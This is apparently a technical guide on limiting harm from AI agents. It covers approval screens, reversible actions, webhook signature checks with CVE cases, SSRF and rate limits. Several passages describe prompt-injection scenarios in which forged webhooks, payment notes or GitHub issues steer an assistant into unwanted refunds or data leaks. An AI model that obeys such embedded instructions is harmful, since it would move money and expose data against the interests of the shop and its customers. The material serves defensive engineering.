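The evidence for showing more facts is stronger than the evidence for arranging them differently. After adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than an employee would normally see, so the volunteers were probably more alert than usual. They still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best screen.

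For the chair, the shop's screen could show the assistant's proposed payment of 180.00 to the customer's card, that the customer asked only when the chair would arrive, and that the carrier expects to deliver it tomorrow. Software should take these facts from the shop's records, because an assistant that has been misled may summarize them wrongly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether an action can be undone, with a stronger warning if it can't. The approval should cover only the exact call on the screen. If the assistant changes the amount or the recipient afterwards, the shop has to ask for approval again.

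### Making actions reversible

Policies and approvals work only if somebody recognises a bad call before it runs, either when writing the policy or when reviewing the call. Other controls leave time to correct the mistake, so they work even if nobody caught it beforehand.

A preview shows what an action would do without doing it. If the assistant wants to delete duplicate orders, a preview might show that the command matches 4,310 orders, most of which aren't duplicates. The shop should delete only the orders listed in a preview it has approved, since the same search could match others a minute later.

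Staged changes go further by collecting the agent's edits in a draft. Abdelwahab describes how a Railway user can add a service, change a setting or remove a database without affecting the running system, then review the differences, discard any unwanted changes and deploy the rest. Railway's own assistant stages every destructive operation this way. The shop could do the same with prices, so that an employee reviews one list of changes instead of approving each edit.

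Some actions have to take effect at once, but the shop can delay the part that it can't undo. It can hide a deleted order immediately and erase the data after 48 hours, as Railway now does with volumes. It can hold each refund for an hour before sending the money, or each mass email for 10 minutes. These delays help only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and 48 hours may be too short for a deletion at the start of a long weekend.

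Backups help the shop recover from mistakes that people notice later. The shop should practise restoring them and keep them in a separate account whose credentials the assistant can't reach, because the deletion at PocketOS also removed access to the backups that the company could restore itself. The agent must not be able to deploy its own draft, shorten a delay or erase a backup, since it could then remove these protections with one more tool call.

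None of this helps with disclosure. The shop can't take back a customer's address once the assistant has sent it to a stranger, so the shop has to stop such a call before it runs.

### OWASP's advice on excessive agency

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used security guidance, calls the underlying problem excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to three causes: tools that do more than the job needs, permissions that are too broad, and high-impact actions that nobody confirms. In its example, an assistant that should only summarise email uses a plugin that can also send it, and a hostile message causes the assistant to forward private information to an attacker. The developer could prevent this by using a plugin that can only read mail, using a read-only token, or requiring the user to press "send".

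OWASP also advises developers to have the system that receives each request check it, rather than let a model decide what is allowed. This matches the shop's refund policy. But OWASP's 2025 text doesn't mention previews, delayed deletion or backups. It classifies logging and rate limits as measures that reduce damage without preventing excessive agency, and delayed deletion and backups would fit that category too.

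Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Citadelo, reports that the new ranking gives data from real incidents a 25% weight, but that the recommended measures have changed little. OWASP (2026) has taken on the Agent Control Standard, a donated project that extends its guidance to enforcement while an agent runs.

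OWASP's first recommendation is to remove unnecessary tools, which is simpler than checking every use of them. If most of the shop's customers only ask where their parcels are, the shop could give the chat assistant no refund tool and send refund requests to a separate form.

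## How can an agent tell a genuine webhook from a forged one?

The shop's refund policy blocks any refund larger than the payment recorded in the order system, which records payments based on the webhooks it receives. Suppose a customer places an order for 32.00 and sends the shop a forged "payment received" event instead of paying. The order system records a payment, and the policy then allows a refund of money the shop never received.

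### Why a public address accepts requests from anyone

The shop's webhook address has to accept requests from the internet so that the payment processor can reach it, which means any other computer can send it requests too. Svix, a company that sells software for sending webhooks, describes a webhook as "just an HTTP POST from an unknown source". A request can name the payment processor as its sender no matter who sent it, because whoever writes the request chooses that name.

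A conventional program reads only a few fixed fields from a webhook event, such as the order number and the amount, so a forger can only falsify those values. If the shop instead passes the event's text to an assistant, the forger can include instructions, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. The event also starts the agent, often when no employee or customer is watching, so the forger doesn't have to hide the instructions in a delivery note and wait for somebody to open the order.

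The shop therefore needs proof of who sent an event before any of its text reaches the model.

### How the sender signs an event

The payment processor and the shop share a secret, which they agree on when the shop registers its webhook address. For each event, the processor computes a tag:

`tag = HMAC-SHA256(secret, id + "." + timestamp + "." + raw body)`

The id is a unique label for the event, the timestamp is when the event was sent, in seconds since 1970, and the raw body is the exact bytes of the message. The processor sends the id, timestamp and tag in the headers `webhook-id`, `webhook-timestamp` and `webhook-signature`, but never sends the secret with the event.

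SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any message into 32 bytes. HMAC applies a hash function H twice, with the secret K mixed in each time:

`HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) || H((K ⊕ ipad) || m))`

Here m is the message, `||` joins two strings, `⊕` is bitwise XOR, and `opad` and `ipad` are fixed constants. A simpler formula, H(K || m), would be unsafe with SHA-256 because anyone who saw one valid tag could append text to the message and compute a valid tag for the result without knowing the secret. The second hash prevents this.

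The format comes from Standard Webhooks, an open specification by a committee that includes people from Zapier and Twilio. Willison (2023), in *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0*, called it loose and thought it worth reading even for developers who don't follow it precisely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini use it for their webhooks, according to Webhook Relay's *Verify Standard Webhooks Webhook Signatures*. Many other services still use their own formats, so a signature check written for one sender may not work for another.

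The sender and the shop hold the same secret, so anyone who steals it from the shop can forge events. Some senders instead sign with a private key that only they hold, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that can't create signatures. Svix recommends the shared secret, which is also more common. Ordinary software checks the signature, so the agent doesn't need the secret, and the shop should keep it where the agent can't read it.

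### Checking a payment event step by step

Suppose a customer pays for order 4417 on 1 December 2026, and the processor sends this event at 10:00 UTC:

`{"type":"payment.received","payment":"pay_903","order":"4417","amount":32.00}`

With the id `msg_81`, the processor computes the tag from this string:

`msg_81.1796119200.{"type":"payment.received","payment":"pay_903","order":"4417","amount":32.00}`

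The shop's software checks the event in six steps:

1. **Keep the raw bytes.** Many web frameworks turn the body into a data structure before the developer's code runs. If the code writes that structure out again, `32.00` may become `32`, and the tag no longer matches. Zapier's *Verify signatures* therefore tells developers to save the body exactly as it arrived.
2. **Recompute the tag.** The software joins the id, the timestamp and the raw body, and applies HMAC with the shop's copy of the secret. Under Standard Webhooks, the secret begins with `whsec_`, and the key is the Base64-decoded remainder. Using the text of the secret as the key is an easy mistake, and it makes every genuine event fail.
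3. **Compare the tags in constant time.** An ordinary comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. With perfect timing, an attacker could find the 32 bytes one by one, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 attempts. Delays on the internet make this very hard, but a comparison that always examines every byte removes the problem.
4. **Check the timestamp.** Svix gives the usual tolerance as 300 seconds. The software refuses anything older than that, and anything dated too far in the future.
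5. **Reject a repeated id.** The software looks the id up in a list of events it has already accepted. If the id is new, it adds it.
6. **Parse the body and act.** Only now does the software read the order number and the amount.

The table shows what happens to the genuine event and to several variations on it.

| What arrives | Tag | Timestamp | Id | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event, at 10:00 | Matches | Current | New | The shop records the payment |
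| The event with the amount changed to 320.00 | Doesn't match | Not checked | Not checked | Refused |
| An exact copy at 10:03 | Matches | 3 minutes old | Repeated | No second payment |
| An exact copy at 10:20 | Matches | 20 minutes old | Not checked | Refused |
| A copy at 10:20 with the timestamp changed to 10:20 | Doesn't match | Not checked | Not checked | Refused |
| The processor's own retry at 10:20 | Matches | Current | Repeated | No second payment |

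In a replay, an attacker sends a copy of a genuine event. The attacker doesn't need the secret, only a complete signed request, perhaps from a log or a monitoring service that stores headers and bodies. The timestamp limits how long the copy works, and the id stops it from working twice within that time. Both protections depend on the tag covering the timestamp and id, because otherwise the attacker could replace them with new ones.

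The last row is a retry, not an attack. Senders repeat an event when they don't receive a confirmation, for example because the shop's server was restarting. Openlayer, another company that follows Standard Webhooks, keeps the id the same across retries but gives each attempt a new timestamp. The shop should answer a repeated event with a success code, or the processor will keep sending it.

Retries also determine how long the shop must remember each id. With a tolerance of 300 seconds in both directions, an attacker's copy can pass the timestamp check for at most 10 minutes. But a genuine retry may come hours later with a fresh timestamp, so the shop should keep ids for as long as the processor keeps retrying. That period varies between processors. The IETF's *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (2026), a draft for a common standard, notes that senders differ widely in how they retry,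 label events and handle replays.

If the shop saves the id and then crashes before recording the payment, it will discard the retry as a duplicate and never record it. The shop can avoid this by saving the id and the payment in a single database transaction. This also handles two copies that arrive at the same moment, provided the database rejects duplicate ids.

### Replay checks that missed replays

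The open-source agent OpenClaw has a phone call plugin that receives webhooks from telephone services. In 2026 the project fixed three flaws in how the plugin recognised repeated events. Each flaw allowed an attacker with one signed request to get past the replay check, even though the signature check worked as intended.

In one case, according to GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026), the plugin identified each event by a header that the signature didn't cover, so changing that header made an old request look new. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32053* (2026) describes another case, in which the plugin gave an event a new random id each time it parsed it, so two copies of the same event never matched. The plugin now keeps the telephone service's own id. It also checks a token for each turn of a call before changing the call's state, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25491 · Npm · Openclaw*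 (2026).

The third flaw was that the signature check sorted the parameters in the web address, while the replay check used the address as it arrived. OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026) explains that an attacker could reorder the parameters, which left the signature valid but made the request look new. A replay check has to use the same data, in the same form, as the signature check.

### Five ways to leave out the check

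Several other projects had a more basic problem in 2026. They could accept a forged event without a valid signature. Each flaw below has a CVE number, a public identifier for a security flaw.

| Software | Mistake | What a forged event could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typebot | No signature check | Start a chatbot's workflows | Version 3.17.0 |
| PraisonAI | Check skipped when no secret was set | Send text to an agent as a trusted message | Set the secrets for both services |
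| APIFold | Validator never connected | Store false data that assistants later read | A patch to the source code |
| AutoGPT | The request could select a verifier that did nothing | Run a workflow as its owner | Version 0.6.70 |
| OpenClaw | Development exception reachable from outside | Pass as an event from a telephone service | Version 2026.2.14 |

Typebot is a tool for building chatbots, including ones for WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, signs every webhook, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39969* (2026) records that Typebot didn't check the signature. The webhook address contained two hard-to-guess identifiers, but these also appeared in server logs and Meta's settings pages, and people could pass them on when setting up a connection. A hard-to-guess address is therefore a poor substitute for a signature. Vulners' *CVE-2026-56357 n8n* describes a similar gap in the GitHub event trigger of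 n8n, a program for automating workflows.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a signature check for webhooks from WhatsApp and the project-tracking service Linear. GitLab's *GHSA-x92v-rpx6-p6cw* (2026), which reproduces the project's own advisory, explains that the check ran only if the operator had set a secret. A new installation had no secret, so it accepted every webhook. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61776 · Praisonai · Praisonai* lists this flaw as CVE-2026-57122 and recommends limiting access to the webhook address until the operator has set the secrets.

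When no secret was set, PraisonAI's bot for Linear logged a warning at startup and kept running. A second advisory on the bot, GitLab's *GHSA-fc26-m9pf-v56q* (2026), traces a forged event from the public address into the agent's chat function, after which the bot tried to post the agent's answer. The documentation had told operators to set the secret, but Miggo's *PraisonAI LinearBot processes unsigned webhooks when LINEAR_WEBHOOK_SECRET is missing* notes that it also described running without one. In July, PraisonAI had a similar flaw in its email handling. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-61436* (2026), an attacker could start an agent with any sender address and message. The repeated flaws suggest that the project had a separate check for each service, when one shared check in front of them all would have been harder to forget.

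APIFold turns an API description into a working MCP server. Its developers had written code to check signatures, but the program created its webhook handler without the list of validators. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47769* (2026) explains that the handler looked for a validator, found none and skipped the check without an error. The forged data then went into a database. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47769* (2026) describes how the server later gave this data to assistants as trusted information. The model could therefore read a forged event long after it arrived, through a connection its user had good reason to trust.

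AutoGPT, a platform for running agents, had a separate webhook verifier for each service it supported. It chose the verifier using the service name in the web address, which the sender controls. One service's verifier had inherited a default that accepted everything. NVD's *CVE-2026-72922* records that a request naming that service could reach another service's webhook without needing its secret. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-72922* adds that the workflow then ran with its owner's permissions. The platform should have taken the service name from its own record of the webhook. The default verifier should also have refused every event, so that a developer who forgot to replace it would have noticed at once.

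The OpenClaw flaw came from an option for developers who use ngrok, a program that gives software on a developer's computer a temporary public address and forwards requests to it. Because ngrok runs on the same computer, the requests it forwards appear to come from that computer, even when strangers sent them. The option skipped the signature check, though it was off by default, according to GCVE's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026).

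OpenClaw's developers kept the option but changed what it does. Some telephone services include the webhook's public address in the signature, but a program behind ngrok receives only a local address. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22435 · Npm · Openclaw* explains that the option now lets OpenClaw work out the public address from headers that ngrok adds, so that it can check the signature. Any client can write those headers, and for a related flaw, Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* advises ignoring them unless the operator has named the proxy as trusted.

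### Refusing to run without a secret

Most of these programs continued when something they needed for the check was missing. The common remedy is to stop instead, which engineers call failing closed:

```
at startup, for each webhook address:
    if the secret is missing or empty: stop with an error
    if no verifier is connected: stop with an error

for each event:
    if the verifier does not confirm it: refuse
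```

OpenClaw's plugin for webhooks from Telnyx, a telephone service, used to accept any request when no public key was set. GitHub's *GHSA-4hg8-92x6-h2f3* reports that the plugin now refuses events unless the operator provides the key, with an exception for local development.

The startup check has to treat an empty secret like a missing one. HMAC works with an empty key, so the comparison still runs and appears to protect the address, but anyone can compute a matching tag. New API, a program for managing paid access to AI models, had this flaw in its handling of Stripe payments. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41432* (2026), the secret was empty by default, and an attacker could forge payment events to add credit to an account without paying.

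When software fails closed, a developer has to create a secret even to try it for five minutes, and a shop whose secret disappears during an update stops receiving payment events. Missing real events is usually better than accepting forged ones. The processor will resend the missed events for a while, and an employee will notice the missing payments, but a forged event may go unnoticed.

A startup check can't help if the developers never wrote a signature check, as with Typebot. Svix recommends testing for this by sending two forged events to a staging copy of the webhook address, one without a signature and one with an invented signature. The server should refuse both with status code 401 and change nothing. If it reports success, it is accepting forged events. An internal error usually means that the server tried to read the body before checking the signature. Svix also advises against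 explaining the refusal, since the explanation could show an attacker which part of the forgery to fix.

This test would probably have caught the flaws in Typebot and APIFold, and the one in PraisonAI if the tester had used a fresh installation. It would have missed the AutoGPT flaw unless somebody also sent requests under the names of other services, and the OpenClaw flaw unless the requests came through ngrok. The shop should therefore test the configuration it actually runs, from outside its own network.

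### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature proves that somebody with the secret sent this exact message, but the message may include text that someone else wrote. Suppose the shop's developers use an agent that starts whenever somebody opens an issue, a public report of a problem, in their GitHub repository. A stranger opens an issue that contains instructions for the agent. GitHub puts the text into a webhook and signs it, so the signature check succeeds.

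Payment events can have the same problem. If the processor lets customers add a note to a payment, a genuine "payment received" event may include a note asking the assistant to refund the order. Archestra's *The A2A protocol in 5 bullet points* makes this point about messages between agents. It advises treating the body of even an authentic message as data, because the sending agent may have read a hostile issue.

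Labelling the text as data offers limited protection, because Ye and colleagues found that a model can still process it as a user's request. The shop has to assume that some instructions will get through and decide which actions an event is allowed to trigger.

### Limiting what an event can start

A program can handle most events without a model. When a payment arrives, the program can mark the order as paid and send a standard confirmation. The shop can list the event types it expects, assign a fixed action to each and ignore the rest.

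If a model does have to read an event, such as a customer's written reason for disputing a payment, the shop can limit the damage in four ways:

- The program passes on only the fields that the task needs. A payment note never reaches the model if the task concerns only the amount.
- The model gets a small set of tools. An assistant that sorts disputes could add a label and draft a reply for an employee, without any tool for refunds or email.
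- Each event gets a new session. Hostile text from one event then doesn't stay in the context when the model reads the next.
- The session runs under an identity of its own with few permissions. At AutoGPT, a forged event was especially harmful because the workflow ran as its owner.

The refund policy also needs a rule for sessions started by an event. It compares the order's customer with the logged-in customer, but an event arrives without a login. If the program used the customer named in the event instead, the comparison would always succeed and prove nothing. The policy should refuse refunds in these sessions or hold them for an employee.

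### Confirming a payment with the processor

For an event that affects money, the shop can treat the webhook as a hint that something has changed and ask the processor for the facts. After checking the signature, the program takes the payment's number from the event and looks it up with the shop's own key:

`GET https://payments.example/payments/pay_903`

It then compares the answer with the shop's records. The payment must be complete, belong to order 4417, match its price and currency, and not already count towards another order.

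The program must look up the payment at the processor's address in its own settings, even if the event includes a link to the payment. Otherwise a forged event could direct the program to a server that falsely confirms the payment, and the program might send that server the shop's key.

Looking up the payment in the processor's records would expose an invented payment even if the signature check had failed to catch it. The lookup also helps with genuine events that arrive late or in the wrong order, which signatures don't address. If the bank has reversed a payment since the event was sent an hour ago, the event is out of date, but the processor's record is current. Some senders include only an identifier in their webhooks so that the receiver has to fetch the details.

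The shop still needs the signature check, because without it a stranger could make the shop send thousands of lookups to the processor. The lookup also doesn't show whether the text it returns is safe, since a hostile payment note will be in the processor's records too.

### When an outsider supplies the address

An agent's server also sends requests to addresses that other people provide. A customer may paste a link to a photo of a damaged chair and ask the assistant to look at it. If the shop's server fetches any address it receives, an outsider can submit one that only the server can reach, such as an administration page on the shop's internal network. This attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), is another form of the confused deputy problem, in which the outsider uses the server's access to the internal network.

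The most valuable target is often a cloud machine's internal metadata address, which supplies credentials. An attacker who gets the server to fetch this address may be able to read the credentials in the tool's output or in an error message.

The model often chooses the address, which makes SSRF easier to attempt. Syed (2026), in the single-author draft *MCP Security Considerations*, says that MCP servers tend to trust the arguments of a tool call because they come from an approved application. But a model wrote those arguments, possibly after reading a hostile page, so Syed recommends that servers treat all of them as untrusted. *Otto Support*, by the security company Bishop Fox, describes recent SSRF flaws in three agent tools: Microsoft's file converter MarkItDown, OpenClaw, and an MCP server for Atlassian's products.

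An attacker can also supply an address before the model does anything. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client finds authorization metadata by following addresses from the server, and a malicious server can supply internal ones. MCP's security guidance requires clients that run on a server to consider this risk, but lets their developers choose the protections. Authorization servers are also at risk, because under the newer way of registering clients they fetch a file from an address that an unknown client provides.

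### How to check an address before calling it

The simplest control is a list of permitted hosts. A parcel-tracking tool only needs to reach the carriers the shop uses, so it can refuse all other hosts. A tool that opens customers' links can't have such a list, so it needs to block the addresses that an outsider should never reach.

| Address range | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1` | The server itself |
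| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16`, `fc00::/7` | Private networks |
| `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | The local network link, including cloud metadata services |

For each link, the shop's software could proceed in this order:

1. It refuses any address that doesn't use HTTPS.
2. It looks up the host name and compares every resulting numerical address with the table. A harmless-looking name can point to an internal machine, so checking the name alone isn't enough.
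3. It connects to the numerical address it has just checked, without looking up the name again. Otherwise an attacker who controls the name could change where it points between the check and the connection.
4. If the answer is a redirect, it stops or repeats the first three steps for the new address.
5. It gives the model only the content it asked for, and replaces a detailed network error with a general one.

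Developers shouldn't write the comparison in step 2 themselves, because the same numerical address can be written in several ways, including in octal and hexadecimal, and home-made checks often miss some. Model Context Protocol's guidance also suggests sending such requests through an egress proxy, a separate program that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that blocks internal destinations. The proxy still works if the developer of one tool forgets a step. It needs to look up names and make the connections itself, or the gap in step 3 returns.

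None of these steps protects other people's public servers. A misled assistant can still send a customer's data to an attacker's website in a URL, because that website also has an ordinary public address. Only a list of permitted hosts or a check on the request's content would stop that.

### Callbacks between agents

Agents increasingly give each other webhook addresses. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies work together. Suppose the shop's assistant uses it to ask a carrier's agent to trace a lost parcel. The search takes hours, so the shop registers an address where the carrier's agent can report progress. The shop has to recognise genuine reports, and the carrier has to check that the address is safe to call.

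The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the shop supply credentials along with the address, and requires the carrier's agent to send them in a header with each report. A bearer token gives weaker protection than a Standard Webhooks signature because it is the same for every report, so anyone who finds it in a log can write new reports. The specification recommends a separate token for each registration, which reduces this risk. But the credentials are optional, as is a separate token for the task, and a shop that supplies neither can't check who sent a report.

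The specification is also inconsistent about what the receiver must do. Where it defines the reports, it requires the receiver to check that the task is one it expects and only recommends verifying the source, but its security chapter reverses the two. The shop should do both. It can then fetch the task's current state from the carrier's agent, as it would look up a payment. It should also expect duplicates, because the carrier may send a report more than once.

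The carrier sends its reports to an address supplied by an outsider, the shop. The specification recommends that the sending agent refuse private, local and link-local addresses and use a list of permitted ones where possible. Svix notes that nothing in these rules requires the shop to prove that it owns the address. A malicious client could register a stranger's server and have the carrier's agent send it unwanted requests. The carrier could prevent this by first sending a random value to the address and starting the reports only after the receiver returns it. Svix also advises agents to sign their reports with HMAC, which the specification leaves to each developer.

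The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no finished rules for webhooks yet. Its roadmap after the July 2026 release lists webhooks as planned work, so that servers can report a finished task without the client having to keep checking. An MCP working group is responsible for defining how clients subscribe, how servers deliver events and in what order events arrive, according to its charter.

Smithery, a company that hosts and connects MCP servers, already offers signed webhooks in preview. According to Smithery's documentation, the subscriber generates a secret of 24 to 64 random bytes and gives the MCP server this secret and an HTTPS address. The server then signs each event in the Standard Webhooks format. Unlike A2A's bearer token, this signature covers each event's body and timestamp.

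Subscriptions in the preview expire unless the subscriber renews them, so a forgotten address eventually stops receiving events. The subscriber can also replace the secret at renewal. Smithery advises servers to sign with both the old and the new secret for a short time. The signature header can hold several signatures and the receiver accepts the event if any of them matches, so the shop can change its secret without losing an event. After a leak, though, it should drop the old secret immediately.

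## How does rate limiting bound the damage from repeated actions?

Even if every webhook is genuine and every refund passes the policy check, the shop's assistant can issue too many refunds. The policy caps each refund at the price paid, but a poisoned tool description or a faulty script could lead the assistant to refund thousands of different orders, with each refund looking correct. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total. A rate limit restricts how many such refunds or orders can go through before somebody notices.

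### Limits designed for servers

Many services already limit requests, mainly to keep their servers available and their costs predictable. Microsoft, for example, describes its limits for AI endpoints on Azure Databricks, a data platform, as a way to manage capacity and costs. AWS allows each account 1,000 requests a second to its service for running agents, and customers can ask for more. If the payment processor had the same limit, the assistant could still issue 1,000 refunds of $50 every second, a total of $50,000.

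These limits count all requests equally, even though the harm depends on what each request does. In AWS's gateway, which passes calls from agents to tools, a request counts as one unit no matter how long it takes, according to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*.

| Action | Requests | Better measure of the possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up 40 orders | 40 | Customers whose data the assistant reads |
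| Refunding $50 | 1 | Money refunded |
| Emailing 5,000 customers | 1 | Recipients |
| Deleting 4,310 orders | 1 | Records deleted |

A limit of 30 requests an hour would stop the lookups, which are probably harmless, and allow everything else in the table. The shop therefore needs a separate limit for each sensitive action, measured in units that reflect the harm.

### The token bucket

A common way to limit an action is the token bucket. Its tokens are only a count, unrelated to access tokens or to the pieces of text that a model processes. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each refund takes one token, and the shop's software refuses a refund if less than one token is left:

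```
allow_refund():
    tokens = min(b, tokens + r * (now - last_update))
    last_update = now
    if tokens < 1: refuse
    tokens = tokens - 1
    allow
```

Fairvisor's *Rules & Descriptors*, the documentation for a traffic-control product, gives an example of a bucket that holds 200 tokens and refills at 100 tokens a second. Those numbers suit server traffic. For refunds, the shop would use a much smaller bucket that refills more slowly.

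The method gives a firm upper limit. At the start of any period of length t, the bucket contains at most b tokens, and it gains at most r·t more during the period. Every refund uses one, so:

`refunds in time t ≤ b + r·t`

If no refund can exceed v, the shop loses at most v(b + r·t). This limit holds whatever the model's inputs and outputs, provided the assistant has no other way to issue refunds.

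Suppose the shop caps each automatic refund at $50 and sets b = 5 and r = 10 an hour. If an employee notices a fault after two hours, at most 5 + 10 × 2 = 25 refunds have gone through, worth up to $1,250. Without a limit, an assistant that issues one refund a second would have issued 7,200, worth up to $360,000.

| Time until somebody notices | Most refunds with the limit | One refund a second without it |
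|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 ($300) | 600 ($30,000) |
| 2 hours | 25 ($1,250) | 7,200 ($360,000) |
| 48 hours | 485 ($24,250) | 172,800 ($8,640,000) |

The loss still grows the longer a fault runs, as the last row shows for a whole weekend. The shop can shorten that time by alerting an employee at the first refusal. At one refund a second, the bucket empties in about five seconds, so the alert goes out almost immediately.

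### Why an hourly count can admit twice its limit

Some products count requests in fixed time windows instead. OpenResty's *Limit Request Count*, a guide to a web gateway, describes a counter that resets with each window, and suggests using it to limit login attempts, password resets and other sensitive operations. Zuplo, another gateway company, has a similar policy with a default window of 60 minutes.

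Suppose the shop allows 10 refunds in each clock hour. A faulty assistant could issue 10 at 10:59 and another 10 at 11:00, when the counter restarts. That makes 20 refunds in about a minute, twice the hourly limit.

A sliding window avoids this by counting the refunds in the 60 minutes before each new one. The software has to store the time of every recent refund, which takes little storage for 10 refunds, but the same method takes much more for millions of web requests.

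| Method | Most refunds in two minutes | Most refunds in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 an hour | 20 | 30 |
| Sliding window, 10 an hour | 10 | 20 |
| Token bucket, b = 5, r = 10 an hour | 5 | 25 |

The fixed window allows up to 30 because a two-hour period that starts at 10:59 overlaps three clock hours. The token bucket allows more than the sliding window over two hours, but it is the strictest during a sudden burst, before anyone has had time to react.

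### One limit for each agent, or one for all

The maximum damage also depends on whose actions each limit counts. If the shop runs 20 copies of its assistant and each has its own bucket, a fault that affects all of them could cause 20 × 25 = 500 refunds in two hours, worth $25,000. The total also multiplies if each API key has its own bucket, and anyone who can create keys can then raise it.

AWS's gateway lets developers choose how to group requests. In one of AWS's examples, all users on a basic plan share a limit of 100 requests a minute. One busy user could use up the whole allowance, so the developer adds a second limit of 20 a minute for each user, and every request has to pass both. The shop could similarly limit automatic refunds to one per customer per day and 10 an hour overall.

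Mistakes in how requests are grouped can remove the limit without causing an error. If a developer sets limits only for named users, everyone else has no limit beyond AWS's own quotas. AWS warns against grouping by a value that changes with each request, such as a request ID, because every request could then start with a full bucket. An assistant that signs in under its own identity instead of the customer's doesn't match the limits for individual customers, so it needs its own limit.

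Microsoft's *Tutorial 49*, a guide to its toolkit for governing agents, describes limits that cover a whole group of agents. One allows three transfers a minute across all of them, and another restricts how many different agents can write to a database within 30 seconds.

### Where the counter must be

The rate limit's counter belongs in software on the only route to the payment processor, such as the credential broker or the service that runs the refund policy. The assistant can't keep the count itself because the model may miscount, a restart clears its context, and a second copy of the assistant has no access to the first copy's count. All copies must share the counter, and it must survive a restart.

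Parallel calls create another problem. Suppose one token is left and two assistants request a refund at the same moment. If the software first reads the counter and subtracts later, it may read "1" for both and allow both. With 20 assistants, it could allow 20 refunds on one token. The check and the subtraction must therefore be a single step that nothing can interrupt, which programmers call an atomic operation. In a database, it can be one command:

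`UPDATE refund_limit SET tokens = tokens - 1 WHERE tokens >= 1`

The database applies such commands to the counter one after another. If a command changes nothing, no token was left, and the software refuses the refund. The refill has to happen in the same transaction.

A rule that looks correct can contain the same mistake. AWS customers use the Dogwood language to write rules about an agent's earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third.

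Microsoft's toolkit seems to have this gap, since Microsoft describes it as checking an action, running it, and only then recording it. In Microsoft's example, the third transfer is also refused, even though the stated maximum is three. Developers should test a limit at its boundary and with several calls at once.

If the software counts requests, a failed refund still uses a token. The software can return the token once the processor confirms that it paid nothing. After a timeout, the software should not return the token, because the refund may have gone through.

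The shop also has to decide what happens when the counter is unavailable. API7's gateway returns an error by default and lets requests through only if the operator changes a setting, while AWS's gateway allows the request. Letting requests through makes sense for order lookups, which customers need and which do little harm, but refunds can wait until the counter is back.

### When a refund times out

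Many repeated actions begin with an ordinary network fault. Suppose a cup in order 4417 arrives broken, and the assistant refunds 8.00 of the 32.00 that the customer paid:

1. The handler sends the refund to the payment processor.
2. The processor pays the customer, but the connection drops before its answer arrives.
3. The handler reports a timeout to the model.
4. The model tries again, and the processor pays another 8.00.

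The refund policy doesn't stop the second payment, because 16.00 is still less than the customer paid. If the order system records only confirmed refunds, it doesn't even count the first payment.

An idempotency key prevents the double payment. The handler creates the key, saves it, and sends it with the refund. The processor stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the processor returns the stored result without paying again. Dakota, a payments company, requires a key on every POST request to its interface for agents. Programs normally use POST, an HTTP method, to create something, such as a payment.

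The key prevents a duplicate refund only if the retry reuses it. A program that resends a failed request can easily reuse the key, but a model retries by writing a new tool call. If the handler creates a key for each tool call, the retry gets a new key and the processor pays twice. The handler should tie the key to the refund the shop intends to make, for example `refund-4417-1`, and reuse it until the result is known. If a second cup turns out to be broken, the shop's software opens a new refund case with the key `refund-4417-2`. A key made only from the order number and the amount would wrongly block that second refund.

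Payment processors usually delete idempotency keys after a while, so before retrying a refund the next day, the handler should check whether the first attempt went through. It should also check before retrying with any service that doesn't support these keys. If it can't find out, an employee should decide whether to retry.

Retries also need pauses. With exponential backoff, the handler waits 1 second after the first failure, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after later ones, before giving up. Adding a random amount to each pause keeps many assistants from retrying at the same moment and overloading a service that has just recovered.

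Only one layer of the software should retry. If the network library, the handler and the model each make up to three attempts, a single refund can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The handler should retry only after faults that may be temporary, such as a timeout, and not after a refusal. If a refund is refused because of the refund limit, the handler can send the model a message that an employee will deal with it, since a bare error message might only prompt another attempt.

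A retry with the same idempotency key doesn't pay out more money, so a cap on attempts is enough to limit retries, and they don't need to use more tokens from the refund bucket.

### Limits on value, recipients and failures

If the shop limits only the number of refunds, it has to assume the largest possible amount for each one when calculating its maximum loss. It can also limit the total amount refunded. Zuplo's *Complex Rate Limiting Policy* describes counters that rise by an amount taken from the request, so a refund of $32 could add 32 to the count. If the shop allows at most $1,000 in any 24 hours, a fault that runs for 48 hours costs at most $2,000 instead of $24,250.

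For email, the shop should count recipients, since one call can reach every customer. Dogwood has an operator that counts the distinct values within a period, according to InfoQ, and a rule could apply it to email addresses. A mailing list would still count as one recipient, so the shop should block lists or count their members. Refunds can be dangerous even when they all go to one recipient, because many payments to the same card may mean that one person has found a way to mislead the assistant.

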